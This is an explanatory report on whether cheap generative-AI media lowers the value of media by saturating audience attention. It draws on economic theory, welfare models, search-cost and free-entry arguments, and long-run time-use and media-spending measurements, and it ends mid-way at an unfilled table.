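# Does generative AI lower the value of media by saturating attention? Theory, past surges in supply, and the evidence so far

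## What the saturation argument claims

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video from a short written instruction. It has made new media very cheap to produce, but people have no more hours in the day. Some writers conclude that it must lower the value of media. They reason that audiences have no spare attention, so every hour spent on an AI song or video is taken from something else, and the average work becomes worth less. Attention here means the time people give to media and the mental effort they make during that time. Saturation is the state in which more media no longer raises total attention, so one work can gain an audience only at the expense of another.

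The idea is much older than AI. In 1971 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, published an essay on organizations in a world rich in information. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long passages of it. Simon wrote that whether a world is rich in rabbits depends on how much lettuce there is for them to eat, and that a world with many rabbits is soon short of lettuce. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

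Simon added that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He used to suggest that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel, and Simon allowed that the benefits perhaps still outweighed the cost. He argued that attention is scarce and that people and organizations need to allocate it well, but not that more information leaves them worse off. His rule for designers was that a computer eases the load on an organization only if it takes in more information than it gives out. Generative AI can fail that test by writing a hundred reports, or meet it by reading a hundred and passing on two.

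### What cheap creation changes

Making a book or a film costs money, and so does getting it to an audience. In *Media Mental Model*, an outline of the industry that he last revised in June 2026, the media analyst Doug Shapiro writes that the internet drove the cost of distribution toward zero and that generative AI is now doing the same to the cost of creation.

Some film productions shoot actors in front of a digital environment that the camera can move through. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) report in *Dream Machine* that building one used to take four people about two weeks, and now takes a written prompt and the time a model needs to render the scene. They estimate that the cost fell by a factor of 10 to 100 within twelve months. This is a practitioner's estimate for one stage of production, and the actors, the director and the story still cost what they did.

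Lower costs also change which works are worth making. Suppose a short video can expect to earn 50 cents. Nobody would spend a day making it, but if the computing costs five cents, making one is profitable, and so is making ten thousand. Shapiro's 2025 essay *Trust is the New Oil* compares this with email spam. Bulk mail costs so little to send that spammers carry on even against good filters. Legitimate senders suffer too. By his figures, the share of recipients who click on a link in legitimate senders' messages fell from 4–6% in 2010 to about 2%. The comparison suits social feeds better than catalogues. Spam reaches people who did not ask for it, whereas an unplayed song on a streaming service takes up no listener's time unless it gets in the way of a search.

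"AI slop" is a disparaging name for AI output that people make in bulk with little effort. An article in Scientific American describes its effects much as Simon might have, saying that slop costs its makers almost nothing but takes up everyone else's attention and makes them doubt what they see.

### Three present-day versions

Yancey Strickler's *AI content inflation* (December 2026) borrows the term "inflation" from monetary economics. Strickler argues that platforms reward people for publishing more and AI lets them publish as much as they like, so people will soon be able to say everything and find that nobody wants to hear it. He half-seriously proposes a central bank for artists that would set a "global unsubscribe rate", so that everyone who publishes loses some followers each time.

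When a government prints money, each note buys less, but the country has as many houses and loaves of bread as before. Content inflation in this strict sense would mean that each post gets less attention, but audiences as a group lose nothing. Strickler expects something worse, since he also predicts that the flood of content will destroy trust and goodwill.

Woodbridge and O'Hare consider only how saturation affects people who make media. They say that adults' media use has been roughly stable at eleven or twelve hours a day for at least a decade, while output has grown by orders of magnitude. The ratio of attention to output must therefore fall, and in their view working artists depend on that ratio for their living. They still expect the new tools to yield valuable work, especially from communities that could never afford professional production.

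Shapiro shares the premise and is the most explicit about who gains. He argues that time spent with media has reached its practical ceiling, at more than 75% of waking hours for American adults. In his account, growing supply then lowers what the industry earns per hour, and media becomes mostly a zero-sum game for the companies and people in it. Yet he names consumers as the clearest beneficiaries, because they get more choice, lower prices and better ways to find things.

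### Four claims that can be true or false separately

The saturation argument, in its full form, combines four claims:

1. Total attention is fixed.
2. AI works take attention from other works.
3. The average value of media falls.
4. The total value of media falls.

If total attention is fixed, any hour people spend on an AI work must come from other works. AI works that attract no audience take nothing, so a million songs that nobody plays leave every other song's audience unchanged. Economists call the part of a new work's audience that comes from existing works "business stealing", and under a fixed total this is the new work's entire audience. If the total can grow, some of the audience can be new. For example, a parent who has a chatbot write a bedtime story on an evening that would otherwise have had none takes no reader from any author.

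Writers disagree about whether there is unmet demand for media content. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2025) argues that people collectively want more content than humans can supply, and that slop fills part of the gap. DataEthics.eu's *Media Overload*, a commentary first published in the Danish newspaper *Politiken*, calls the belief that humanity needs more media content a fundamental error. Both are statements of position, and neither gives a measurement that would settle how much of an AI work's audience is new.

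The saturation argument usually assumes a limit on hours, but the marketing writer Seth Godin describes a limit on appetite in *The end of the content shortage* (2026), on Seth's Blog. For generations, he writes, content created demand for more content, as when a few films made people want more films and radio sold records. Then audiences hit "the wall of enough", and the boredom of endless supply began to reduce their appetite. The two accounts differ on what people would do with an extra free hour. If time is the limit, they would spend much of that hour on media. If they have simply had enough, they would do something else, and total attention to media could even shrink as supply grows.

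A fall in the average value of media is a much weaker result than a fall in the total value, and "average" can refer to two quite different numbers.

### Value per title, value per hour and income

The value of an hour with a book or film is defined here as the most its user would pay for it. The total value of media is the sum of these values over all the hours people spend. Value per title is that total divided by the number of published works, including those nobody uses. Value per hour is the total divided by the number of hours spent. Consumer surplus is the total value minus what users pay, and producer income is what the makers receive.

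In a hypothetical market, 100 works share 1,000 hours of attention. People value each hour at $2, so the total value is $2,000, or $20 per work. Then 200 AI works appear and take 40 of those hours. The table compares a case where people value each hour with the AI works at $2.50 with one where they value it at $1. In both cases, audiences are assumed to pay 50 cents per hour, whatever they choose.

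| | Before AI | AI hours worth $2.50 | AI hours worth $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total value | $2,000 | $2,020 | $1,960 |
| Value per hour | $2.00 | $2.02 | $1.96 |
| Value per title | $20.00 | $6.73 | $6.53 |
| Income of the original makers | $500 | $480 | $480 |
| Consumer surplus | $1,500 | $1,520 | $1,460 |

Value per title drops by about two thirds whether audiences gain or lose. For it to stay at $20, each of the 40 hours spent on AI works would have to be worth $102. When the number of titles triples and total hours stay fixed, the drop in value per title is almost entirely due to arithmetic, so it reveals very little about whether people enjoy their media more or less. Value per hour is informative because, with fixed hours, it rises and falls with total value.

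The original makers lose 4% of their income in both cases. If competition also pushed the price down to 40 cents an hour, they would receive $384, a fall of 23%. Consumer surplus would then be higher than at the start even in the bad case ($1,560 against $1,500), because audiences would save more on price than they lost in quality. This is roughly the outcome Shapiro expects. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) describes a similar loss for freelance writers, in which AI took some of their jobs and also lowered the value of the work they still had, because competent text had become almost free.

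In the bad case, people give up an hour worth $2 for one worth $1. One reason is a lower price. Another is that people often cannot judge a work until they have spent time on it, and on many platforms a feed picks the next item for them. A larger supply can also do harm even if nobody enjoys a single AI work, because it raises search cost, the time and effort it takes to find something worth reading, hearing or watching. If sorting through 300 titles instead of 100 used up ten of the 960 hours that went to the original works, the $20 gain in the good case would vanish. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, build a formal model around such a clutter cost, in which total welfare can rise or fall as AI output grows.

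These sums ignore the cost of production, so they don't count the labour AI saves. They also cover a single moment, so they leave out how producers' income affects the value audiences get later. If the original makers earn less and some of them give up, audiences will lose the works those makers would have produced.

### Why hours are only a rough measure

The example counts hours because that is what most studies can measure. Attention also includes effort, which can vary greatly from one hour to the next. HispanicAd's *The ‘attention equation’* (2025), which carries an industry report, objects that media companies compare hours watched and overlook the quality of that time, as when someone switches between a new show and a phone. Adding up the hours for each medium separately can count the same time twice. Pixel Envy's *‘Slop’ and ‘Content’* relays a distinction between consumption and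 "mere consumption", which covers posts that people scroll past and a gaming stream they half-watch in the background.

Speed also complicates the argument, because people can get through more works in the same number of hours. Carmen Torrijos, a specialist in language and AI who writes for the Spanish government's data portal datos.gob.es (2026), points to people who play podcasts at double speed, watch only the highlights of a video or read an AI summary instead of a report. At double speed, a listener can hear twice as many programmes in the same time. Torrijos says that basic memory of the material seems to hold up in controlled studies, but that people become less able to connect it with earlier knowledge and form their own ideas. If that is right, depth of attention could fall for years while total hours stay the same.

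The value of media could also rise without people spending more time on it. People's time is limited, but Shapiro thinks the intensity of their engagement is not, and that what they will pay depends more on intensity. If a fan comes to care twice as much about a series but still watches it for an hour a week, its value has risen in a way that a survey of time use would not detect.

Because of these gaps, counts of hours and plays can misjudge, in either direction, what audiences have gained or lost, even where they follow producer income fairly well. Suppose an AI piano track replaces a human one at a dinner where nobody is listening closely. The guests lose almost nothing, but on a service that pays by the play, the pianist loses the same royalty as if the guests had listened to every note.

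## What economic models predict when media grow and attention does not

In the hypothetical market with 200 AI works, the outcome for audiences depended on the assumed value of an hour with those works, either $2.50 or $1. Economists can instead derive the value of a larger catalogue from how people choose. They usually use the logit model, in which a person with a free hour picks either one of the available works or something else, such as a walk.

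Each work has an appeal, δ, which is what it offers the average person after allowing for its price. Each person also has a private taste for each work, which can be far above or below the average. People pick the option with the highest total of appeal and private taste. Doing something else has an appeal of zero, so the average person would much rather skip a work with a δ of −3. Such a work still finds an audience because a few people like it a great deal.

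If private tastes follow the extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then a work's share of people's time is e^δ divided by (1 + Σe^δ), where Σ adds up all the works and the 1 stands for doing something else. Consumer surplus is proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δ). Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, use a more general form of this formula to value new songs. They multiply the result by the size of the market and divide it by the value of an extra dollar to consumers, which gives a total in money.

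### An example with 300 works

Suppose 100 works each have a δ of −3. Each contributes e^−3, or 0.0498, so the sum is 4.98 and surplus is ln(1 + 4.98), or 1.788. Cheap production then adds 200 works with a δ of −5. Each contributes 0.0067, about a seventh as much. The table treats every choice as one hour.

| | 100 works | 300 works |
|---|---|---|
| Average appeal | −3.00 | −4.33 |
| Surplus if people can do something else | 1.788 | 1.991 |
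| Surplus if all time goes to media | 1.605 | 1.845 |
| *Share of time if people can do something else:* | | |
| Original works | 83.3% | 68.0% |
| New works | – | 18.4% |
| Something else | 16.7% | 13.6% |

The average work is now much worse, yet people are better off. About 83% of the new works' audience comes from the original works and the rest from other activities.

Dropping the 1 from the formula represents full saturation, where people spend every hour on media whatever is available. All of the newcomers' audience then comes from existing works. Surplus still rises, from 1.605 to 1.845, so saturation alone does not lower the value of media to audiences.

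People gain because they leave an old work only for a new one they like better. In this model, people who pick a work at −5 get as much from the hour, on average, as people who pick a work at −3, because only those with an unusually strong taste for the weaker work choose it. Surplus per title still falls by 63% when people can do something else, because the number of titles has tripled.

The gain would shrink or disappear if the new works were near-copies of one another, if finding a good work took time, if people could not tell in advance what they would like, or if the makers of the original works stopped producing.

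### How different the new works are

The logit formula treats every added work as entirely new. Ackerberg and Rysman (2002), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, criticise this assumption. They contrast it with a model in which products spread out evenly along a line. Two products, one at each end, are a distance of 1 apart. The average distance between products falls to 2/3 with three products and 1/2 with five. In the logit model, products never get closer as more are added, so the formula tends to overstate what people gain from additions.

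The error can be large. If the 200 newcomers were all copies of a single song, they would add only as much surplus as one song, 0.001, but the formula gives 0.203. AI output presumably lies between these extremes, and the gain depends heavily on where it lies.

Aguiar and Waldfogel use a version called the nested logit, which partly deals with this. It has an extra parameter, σ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how readily people swap one song for another instead of doing something else. A value of 0 gives the plain logit. Their preferred estimate for digital songs is 0.751. With this value, the audience shares in the right-hand column of the table imply that audiences gained about 0.051 from the newcomers, a quarter of the plain logit's figure, and that 96% of the newcomers' audience came from the original works.

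Ackerberg and Rysman prefer to estimate from data how fast a market fills up. One of their remedies gives individual tastes less weight as the number of products grows. Another represents shops with limited shelf space, where new products displace older ones. A recommendation feed with a limited number of places could similarly displace older works, and people might then lose access to works they liked better.

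### Unpredictable hits and small audiences

The example also assumed that every newcomer is equally weak. In practice, nobody knows how a song or film will do before its release, and Aguiar and Waldfogel show how this uncertainty affects what listeners gain when releases become cheaper. Suppose that the cost of releasing a song falls from $1,000 to $100. If producers could predict revenue perfectly, the new releases would all be songs that earn between $100 and $1,000. None would be better than the weakest song already on sale, so listeners would gain little. This small gain is the conventional long tail, the benefit of access to many obscure titles.

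If producers predict badly, some of the songs that they expected to earn $300 turn out to be hits. A lower cost then lets them release more works whose success they can't predict, and the gain from these extra works is called the random long tail. In the worked example, if the newcomers' average appeal stays at −5 but 196 of them have a δ of −5.1 and four have a δ of −0.1, surplus rises to 2.379 instead of 1.991. The gain is almost three times as large, and most of it comes from those four works. In Aguiar and Waldfogel's estimates for digital music, the random long tail was worth nearly 20 times as much to consumers as the conventional one.

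Whether AI works bring the same benefit depends on how much they vary. A thousand songs from a generator that always produces similar, passable work would contain few hits. Somebody also has to discover the hits, and Aguiar and Waldfogel expect discovery costs to rise with the number of releases. In principle they count these costs as part of welfare, but in their calculation they subtract only the cost of bringing songs to market.

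A work can also be worth making because a small group wants it badly, even if its average appeal is very low. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers and colleagues accept that the world as a whole has plenty of content, but argue that each person would enjoy some things that do not exist because too few other people want them for sales to cover the cost. Their examples include a conversation with a Power Ranger and a realistic picture of oneself walking on the moon. Or suppose that 30 people would each pay $5 for a history of their village football club. A writer who needs $2,000 will not write it, but a version that costs $10 to generate is worth making if it is good enough for those 30.

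The argument is weaker for other uses on their list. Employees can keep producing reports they do not believe in, dictators can produce propaganda, and scientists can publish many minor papers. In these cases the demand comes from the sender, and the material uses up readers' attention, as Simon described. Cheap production still meets a demand, but it may well leave audiences worse off.

Kommers and colleagues also defend slop on aesthetic grounds. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg condemned kitsch, meaning cheap and formulaic commercial art, in terms that would fit slop. His targets included Tin Pan Alley songs, which many people now call the Great American Songbook, and the painter Norman Rockwell, who now has his own museum. These examples are a good reason to distrust early verdicts on popular art, but because they are the survivors, we can learn little from them about the average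 piece of kitsch.

### Search costs and "information pollution"

In the worked example, 200 new works add 0.203 to surplus, so a search cost of about 0.001 per new work cancels the gain. If people get no surplus while they search, about six extra minutes of searching per hour would also cancel it.

In the same example, the first newcomer adds 0.0011 to surplus and the last adds 0.0009, because each one competes with more works than the one before. If each newcomer also reduces surplus by 0.001 by making the catalogue harder to search, surplus peaks at about 113 newcomers and then falls. A good search engine or recommendation system could keep that reduction far below 0.001 per work, since people never need to see most of the catalogue.

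Zhang and Zhang include a penalty of this kind in a model of a whole market. A buyer's benefit is θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD), where θ is the buyer's taste for quality, q is the quality of the work, and p is the price. The last term is the penalty, which they call information pollution. In it, D is the volume of AI production, η is a scaling factor, and β is how much clutter bothers people. All buyers suffer the penalty, including those who buy only human work. They assume that an AI work costs 5% as much to make as a human one and reaches at most 65% of the quality.

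They argue that there is a critical value of β above which cheaper AI lowers total welfare, even though prices fall. They offer a proof that this threshold exists, but they do not measure it or search costs in any real market. Their baseline value for β is 2.0, which their table of parameters describes as "calibrated to produce Inverted-U welfare", meaning that welfare first rises with AI output and then falls. Because they chose β to produce this pattern, its appearance in the model is not evidence that real markets follow it.

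The baseline comparison of the market before and after AI still shows consumer surplus rising by 321%. Much of the gain comes from meeting unmet demand among people who previously bought nothing, as the share of consumers who buy a work rises from 14.4% to 48.2%. In a saturated market, where everyone's time was already full, there would be no gain from new buyers, but the pollution penalty would remain.

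Zhang and Zhang also simulate 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers over 200 periods. Most of the creators leave, and about 18% survive by moving to more creative work. That figure is not a forecast either, because they chose the parameters with a search program that favoured settings in which some creators survived and penalised those in which all of them quickly disappeared.

### When audiences cannot tell good works from bad

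In the logit model, people know how much they will like a work before they choose it. If they instead knew nothing and picked at random, with all their time going to media, the average appeal of what they got would fall from −3 to −4.33 when the new titles arrived. The average over all titles falls by the same amount in the logit model, but it does no harm there because people can choose well.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how buyers' inability to judge quality can destroy a market. Buyers of used cars cannot tell the good ones from the bad ones, or "lemons", so they offer a price that reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw them. The average quality then falls, and buyers offer even less. Media producers often receive attention instead of money, but careful work can lose out in the same way if it attracts no more attention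 than careless work. Kommers and colleagues list "superficial competence" as a typical feature of slop, which makes this more likely because fluent text or a realistic image used to be a sign of effort.

*An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) models a fixed number of providers who each publish one item per period. Good items take effort to make and poor ones take none, but providers earn the same amount per view for both. Consumers can view only a fraction of the items. They either take items at random or spend effort searching for good ones. Over time, providers and consumers copy whichever strategy is more successful.

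Quality collapses from any starting point if

m × s × (1 − s) × (b_H − b_L) < c_A.

Here m is the number of items, s is the fraction that a consumer can attend to, b_H − b_L is the extra benefit of a good item over a poor one, and c_A is the search cost. The left side is the most a selective consumer can gain over one who picks at random. In one run there are 20 items, consumers can attend to half of them, and a good item is worth 1 more than a poor one. A selective consumer can gain at most 5, but the search cost is 10, so consumers stop searching and providers stop making an effort.

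In another run, a good item is worth 3 more and searching costs only 2, so good work survives. The paper's formulas imply that about 93% of providers then make good items, although fewer than 4% of consumers are selective. Those few selective consumers are enough to make effort worthwhile for providers, and everyone else benefits. The market can still collapse if it starts close enough to that state.

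All these values are illustrative, and Chujyo and colleagues describe their model's link to generative AI as tentative. They suggest that a surge in content would raise the search cost by making good items harder to identify. The model does not include the surge itself, because it keeps the number of providers fixed.

The model's formulas can show what would happen if supply grew while each person could still attend to only ten items. If the number of items rises from 20 to 2,000 in the run where good work survives, and the search cost and everything else stay the same, all consumers become selective and the share of good items falls from 93% to 25%. The average item is worse, but the number of good items rises from about 19 to 500. In this model, extra supply causes a collapse only if it also raises the search cost or makes good items less distinctive.

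### Why too many works may enter

Producers have reasons to publish more than is good for the market as a whole. In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) study a market where each firm pays a set-up cost and then competes. A new firm that takes customers from existing ones counts all its sales as a gain, but the gain to society is the new firm's profit minus the value of the sales the others lose. Too many firms therefore enter when they sell identical products at more than the cost of making one more unit.

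Many more firms can enter than would be best. In one of their examples, with a straight-line demand curve, the best number of firms is three but seven enter, wasting 7.8% of the potential surplus. When the best number is eight, 26 enter, but the waste is only 3.8%.

The worked example has the same gap between private and social gain. The newcomers attract 18.4% of people's time, but total time spent on media rises by only 3.1 percentage points. A platform that pays by the hour would pay the newcomers for the full 18.4%, and most of that money would otherwise have gone to the original makers.

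Variety can lead too few firms to enter a market. When products differ, a new firm offers something people value at more than its price, but it cannot collect the difference as profit. Mankiw and Whinston show that this effect can outweigh business stealing, which leads too many firms to enter. Theory alone cannot establish which effect is larger in media. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* was one of the first attempts to measure the loss from free entry using real data.

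They also ask what happens as the set-up cost approaches zero, roughly as generative AI is doing to the cost of creation. The number of excess firms can grow without limit, yet the total waste disappears because each extra firm costs almost nothing. This holds only if competition also drives the price down towards the cost of one more unit. In their example of a cartel that keeps the price high, firms enter until set-up costs have used up all the profit, so about half of the potential surplus is lost even when the set-up cost is tiny.

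Some media platforms may resemble the cartel in this respect. Suppose a service shares $1,000 equally among all the works it carries. If a work costs $10 to make, people will publish 100 works before another would lose money. If a work costs five cents, they will publish 20,000. Makers spend $1,000 in total either way, so cheaper production saves nothing. Mankiw and Whinston's model does not include the time and effort audiences spend searching, which could be a further loss with 20,000 works instead of 100.

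### When the original makers leave

The last condition for a gain in the worked example was that the original 100 works stayed available. The newcomers reduce each original work's audience by 18%, and some producers may quit as their income falls. One original work contributes as much to the sum as about seven newcomers, so losing 28 original works would cancel the gain from all 200 newcomers. Fewer losses would cancel it if the best producers left first.

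*Market Design for AI* (2026) argues that if AI firms can freely use human work to make something that largely replaces it, people have much less reason to invest in good work. Having AI firms buy the work may not solve this, because a dominant buyer can profit by paying too little to elicit the best level of effort. In the paper's model, original work is even penalized, although one would expect it to earn a premium for being scarce.

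*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) considers how a platform could keep human creators. In its model, works suit different tastes but do not differ in quality. A creator can make one work by hand, at a cost, to suit their own taste. They can also get one from an AI system for free, but cannot control which tastes it will suit. A work earns less when many similar works compete for the same audience.

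Unless the AI system's output matches the spread of tastes exactly, the platform ends up with too many works of some kinds and too few of others, which Chaimanowong calls "AI-slop". If the match is close but imperfect, every creator uses AI unless the platform pays them not to. Each creator publishes at most one work, so if working by hand was already profitable for all of them, AI does not increase the total number of works, and the harm comes entirely from the poor mix.

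The proposed remedy is a bonus for every work whose revenue passes a threshold. The platform does not need to know which works people made, because the bonus encourages people to make what AI undersupplies. In a simulation where the platform's revenue could reach at most 0.9, the bonus raised it from 0.781 to 0.862, and profit after paying the bonuses was 0.806. In a longer simulation, developers retrained the AI system on the platform's content in each of ten periods. Without a bonus, the system's output drifted towards a midpoint between two popular tastes, where there were hardly any consumers.

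Chaimanowong chose the parameters for these simulations rather than estimating them from a real platform. The simulated platform keeps 90% of revenue, whereas the paper puts typical commissions at 30–45%. In this model, creators who can use AI gain from its arrival. The creators who lose are those who cannot or will not use it and whose style the AI system reproduces most often.

Paying creators for training data could have the opposite effect. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform where consumers either buy a work from one of two creators or generate a customised one. As the platform trains its AI on more of the creators' work, the generated works get better and take less effort to prompt. Payments that persuade creators to share their work can therefore improve the AI product that draws customers away from them.

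## Long-run measurements of media supply and time spent

A new work takes less of its audience from existing works if total attention can still grow. Researchers have compared the supply of media with its use since the early 1980s, and audience measurement companies have counted viewing hours for longer.

### Words and minutes arriving at home

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a media scholar at MIT, estimated how many words reached Americans each year from 1960 to 1977 and how many of those words they read or heard. His media included newspapers, television, radio, records, telephone calls and direct mail, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *TMI*. Supply grew by 8.8% a year and consumption by 3.3%. At those rates, supply quadruples in 17 years and consumption rises by about three quarters. These were national totals, and the population was growing by roughly 1% a year, so perhaps a third of the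 extra consumption came from population growth.

Neuman, Park and Panek (2012), in *Tracking the Flow of Information into the Home*, extended the count to 2005 and switched from words to minutes per household per day. They converted print to minutes by assuming that adults read 240 words a minute. For television, they multiplied the number of channels by the hours each one was on the air and by the number of sets in the home. A cable subscriber with 110 channels, the typical number in 2005, thus received 158,400 minutes of television a day on each set. To measure consumption, they collected ratings, diaries and surveys, and took a weighted average where these disagreed.

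In 1960 a typical household could choose among 3.4 television stations, 8.2 radio stations, 1.1 newspapers and a few magazines and books. It had 82 minutes of media available for every minute it consumed, compared with 884 in 2005. Pool's growth rates imply that this ratio was already rising by 5.3% a year in his period, and it rose by an average of 5.4% a year over the 45 years.

The count overstates the growth in television supply, because a second set doubles the measured supply without adding any programmes. The number of working sets per home rose from 1 to 2.7. The count also understates the supply from the internet, because its formula records only whether a home has a connection and so misses nearly all of the web. Google was reportedly tracking about 8.5 billion pages by 2005.

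Despite these faults, the direction of the trend is hard to doubt. Attention per available minute of media fell by about 91% in 45 years, while people spent more time on media. Attention per work can therefore fall steeply without audiences turning away from media as a whole.

Neuman and colleagues think that people could manage 82 minutes of available media for each minute they used, with habit and a few preset radio buttons, but that nobody can sort through 884. People turned to search engines and recommendation systems. Readers had faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1500s, when, according to the historian Ann Blair, scholars complained of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books" and responded with skimming, indexes and compilations.

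### Why consumption rose too

Consumption also grew, though much more slowly than supply. Bohn and Short, in *Measuring Consumer Information*, estimate that Americans used media outside work for an average of 7.4 hours a day in 1960 and 11.8 in 2008, an increase of about 1% a year. Their total includes phone calls, email and computer games. By this measure, total attention was not fixed over this period.

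Some of the extra media time came from other activities. Neuman and colleagues suggest that people spent less time with one another or sitting on the front stoop. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) shows a similar shift in recent years. Between 2015 and 2025, the time Americans spent socialising fell from 41 to 35 minutes a day, while games and leisure computer use rose from 25 to 37 minutes.

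New devices also brought media to places that had lacked it. The average home had five radios in 1960 and eight in 2005, including portable and car radios. Media time also depends on how much free time people have. In 2025, Americans without a job watched 3.6 hours of television a day, compared with 2.0 hours for those with one. Shorter working hours or a larger retired population would therefore probably raise total media time even if supply stayed the same.

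Another part of the growth comes from people using several media at once. Bohn and Short count every stream a person sees or hears, so an hour of answering email in front of the television counts as two hours. By their estimate, Americans slept for seven hours and worked for almost three on an average day. Adding 11.8 hours of media would leave little more than two hours for everything else, including meals, housework and travel, unless people did several things at once.

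Pool had reduced his television figures to allow for partial attention. Bohn and Short did not, because they had no data on how much multitasking had grown since the 1970s. Attention may therefore have grown less than the hours did.

### Fixed habits on home computers

People might also respond to a larger supply by sampling more of it, or by spending less time on each item. Boik, Greenstein and Prince (2016), in *The Empirical Economics of Online Attention*, looked for such changes in records from Comscore, a company that logs the websites people visit. They compared browsing on the main home computers of 40,590 American households in 2008 and 32,750 households in 2013. Streaming video, social media and smartphones spread rapidly between those years.

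Time on the computer fell by about 5%, from roughly 15 hours a week to 14. Chat and news sites lost time to video and social media, but the concentration of households' time across sites hardly changed. Boik and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each site's percentage share of a household's weekly time and adding up the squares, so a household that used only one site would score 10,000. The average was about 2,900 in both years, roughly the score for time split equally among three or four sites. The share of visits that lasted at least ten minutes also stayed at about 75%.

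Boik and colleagues suggest that households behave as if they had a fixed set of time slots to fill. If so, nearly all the time they spend on a new video site on home computers comes from time they would have spent on other sites, much as the saturation argument assumes. Total national hours on home computers still rose by 4–5%, by their estimate, because more households, especially poorer ones, went online.

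The records leave out phones and tablets. Boik and colleagues suspect that people mostly added time on these devices to their computer time, which fell only slightly. Younger and richer households were the most likely to own the devices, yet they did not cut their computer time more than others did. But Boik and colleagues excluded households that browsed very little, about 30% of the total in each year, which weakens this evidence because a family that had moved almost all its online activity to phones could have dropped out of the data.

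### Shorter spells for each topic

The topics people pay attention to can change faster even if their habits stay the same. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, tracked the rise and fall of popular items in several media. On Twitter, a hashtag stayed among the 50 most popular for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. They also found that rises and falls became faster in film ticket sales over several decades and in the use of phrases in books over a century.

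They explain this with a model in which topics compete for limited attention. As people produce and consume more material about a topic, they tire of it sooner and move on. Because the model assumes that attention is limited, its good fit to the data is not a separate test of that assumption. The measurements are still relevant to producers' income, since a work about a current topic has less time to find its audience even if total hours stay the same.

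### A limit on spending

In 1965 Charles Scripps, chairman of the Scripps-Howard newspapers, proposed that the amount people and advertisers spend on media follows the general economy, whatever new media appear. If this is right, a new medium can earn money only by taking it from older ones or by growing with the economy. McCombs (1972) tested the idea in *Mass Media in the Marketplace*, using American data from 1929 to 1968, with funding from Scripps's company.

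Consumers' own spending fits well with the idea that media take a roughly constant share. Media accounted for 3.46% of all consumer spending in 1929 and 3.14% in 1968, with an average of 3.04% across the 40 years. Radio and television did not raise this share for long. Cinema spending peaked at $1.69 billion in 1946, then declined for about a dozen years while television spread.

The fit is looser when advertising is included. Total spending on media fell from nearly 6% of gross national product in 1929 to about 4.25% by the mid-1950s. McCombs also found that national product in one year helped to predict media spending in the next, even after he allowed for earlier media spending, but media spending did not help to predict national product. This supports the idea that the economy determines how much is spent on media, although the two series moved so closely together that their effects are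 hard to separate.

Son and McCombs (1993), in *A Look at the Constancy Principle Under Changing Market Conditions*, found that the share stopped being constant after the mid-1970s, as consumers began to pay for cable television and video recorders. Neuman and colleagues also say that the research Pool began challenges the theory, because it found that time with media grew and that new media did not simply replace old ones.

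Revenue can also rise while viewing time falls. *Media Nations UK 2026*, an annual report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, puts the revenue of commercial television and online video at £18.4 billion in 2025, up 7% on the year before. Time spent watching video at home fell by about 3% that year, so revenue per hour of viewing rose by about 10% before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because only the viewing figure includes the BBC.

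Shapiro expects growing supply to lower what the industry earns per hour, but in this one year in one country it rose. Most of the extra money came from subscription revenue, which grew through higher prices and bundles while the number of subscribers levelled off. Total revenue can also grow while producers who are losing their audience earn less, as commercial broadcasters did when their revenue fell from £4.98 billion to £4.83 billion.

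### Diaries, meters and recall surveys

Estimates of total media time differ by hours because researchers use three different methods. In a time diary, people report their main activity at each point in the previous day. A meter records what a television, computer or phone is doing. In a recall survey, people report how long they usually spend on something.

Estimates of radio listening vary widely by method. In one diary study that Neuman and colleagues cite, Americans listened for four minutes a day, while the ratings company Arbitron put the figure at an hour and 20 minutes. Most people listen while they cook, drive or get dressed, and they report that activity instead. Researchers from Ball State University followed people from morning to night and concluded that Arbitron's figure was more accurate. However, the diary study and Arbitron showed equally steep declines in listening, so a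 method can leave out most listening time and still capture the trend.

The American Time Use Survey is a diary of this kind. In 2025 its interviewers asked about 6,100 people aged 15 and over what they had done the day before. They recorded only the main activity, except when people were looking after children. Respondents sometimes mention a second activity anyway, but Drago and Stewart (2010) found in *Time-use surveys* that these reports are poorer than those from a survey that asks for them directly. The 2025 data have a gap from 30 September to 11 November because of a government shutdown.

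Measurements of television viewing show a similar gap. The diaries show 2.5 hours a day in the last quarter of 2025, while a consumer survey by the television software company TiVo found more than five, the highest level since the pandemic, according to TV Technology. Nielsen, which measures American audiences, put video viewing at about five hours a day in 2012, 98% of it on a television set, according to Mitchell (2012).

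People can also understate their use in surveys. Boik and colleagues cite a 2008 survey in which households reported spending 8.8 hours a week online, while Comscore recorded 15 hours on a single computer. Metered figures can be wrong too, since Comscore's software could keep counting for a while after someone had left the room with a browser open.

Estimates for all media together are much higher than diary totals. According to Fortune (2016), Nielsen found that American adults spent 10 hours and 39 minutes a day on media in early 2016, an hour more than a year earlier. Smartphones accounted for more than half of the increase.

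The market research company EMARKETER's *US Adults Will Spend 12:55 a Day With Media in 2026* (2025) forecast 12 hours and 55 minutes a day, counting an hour on a phone in front of the television as two hours. Its *US Time Spent With Media H2 2026 Update* (2026) raised the forecast by 31 minutes, to a record 13 hours and 26 minutes.

| Source | What it covers | Method | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
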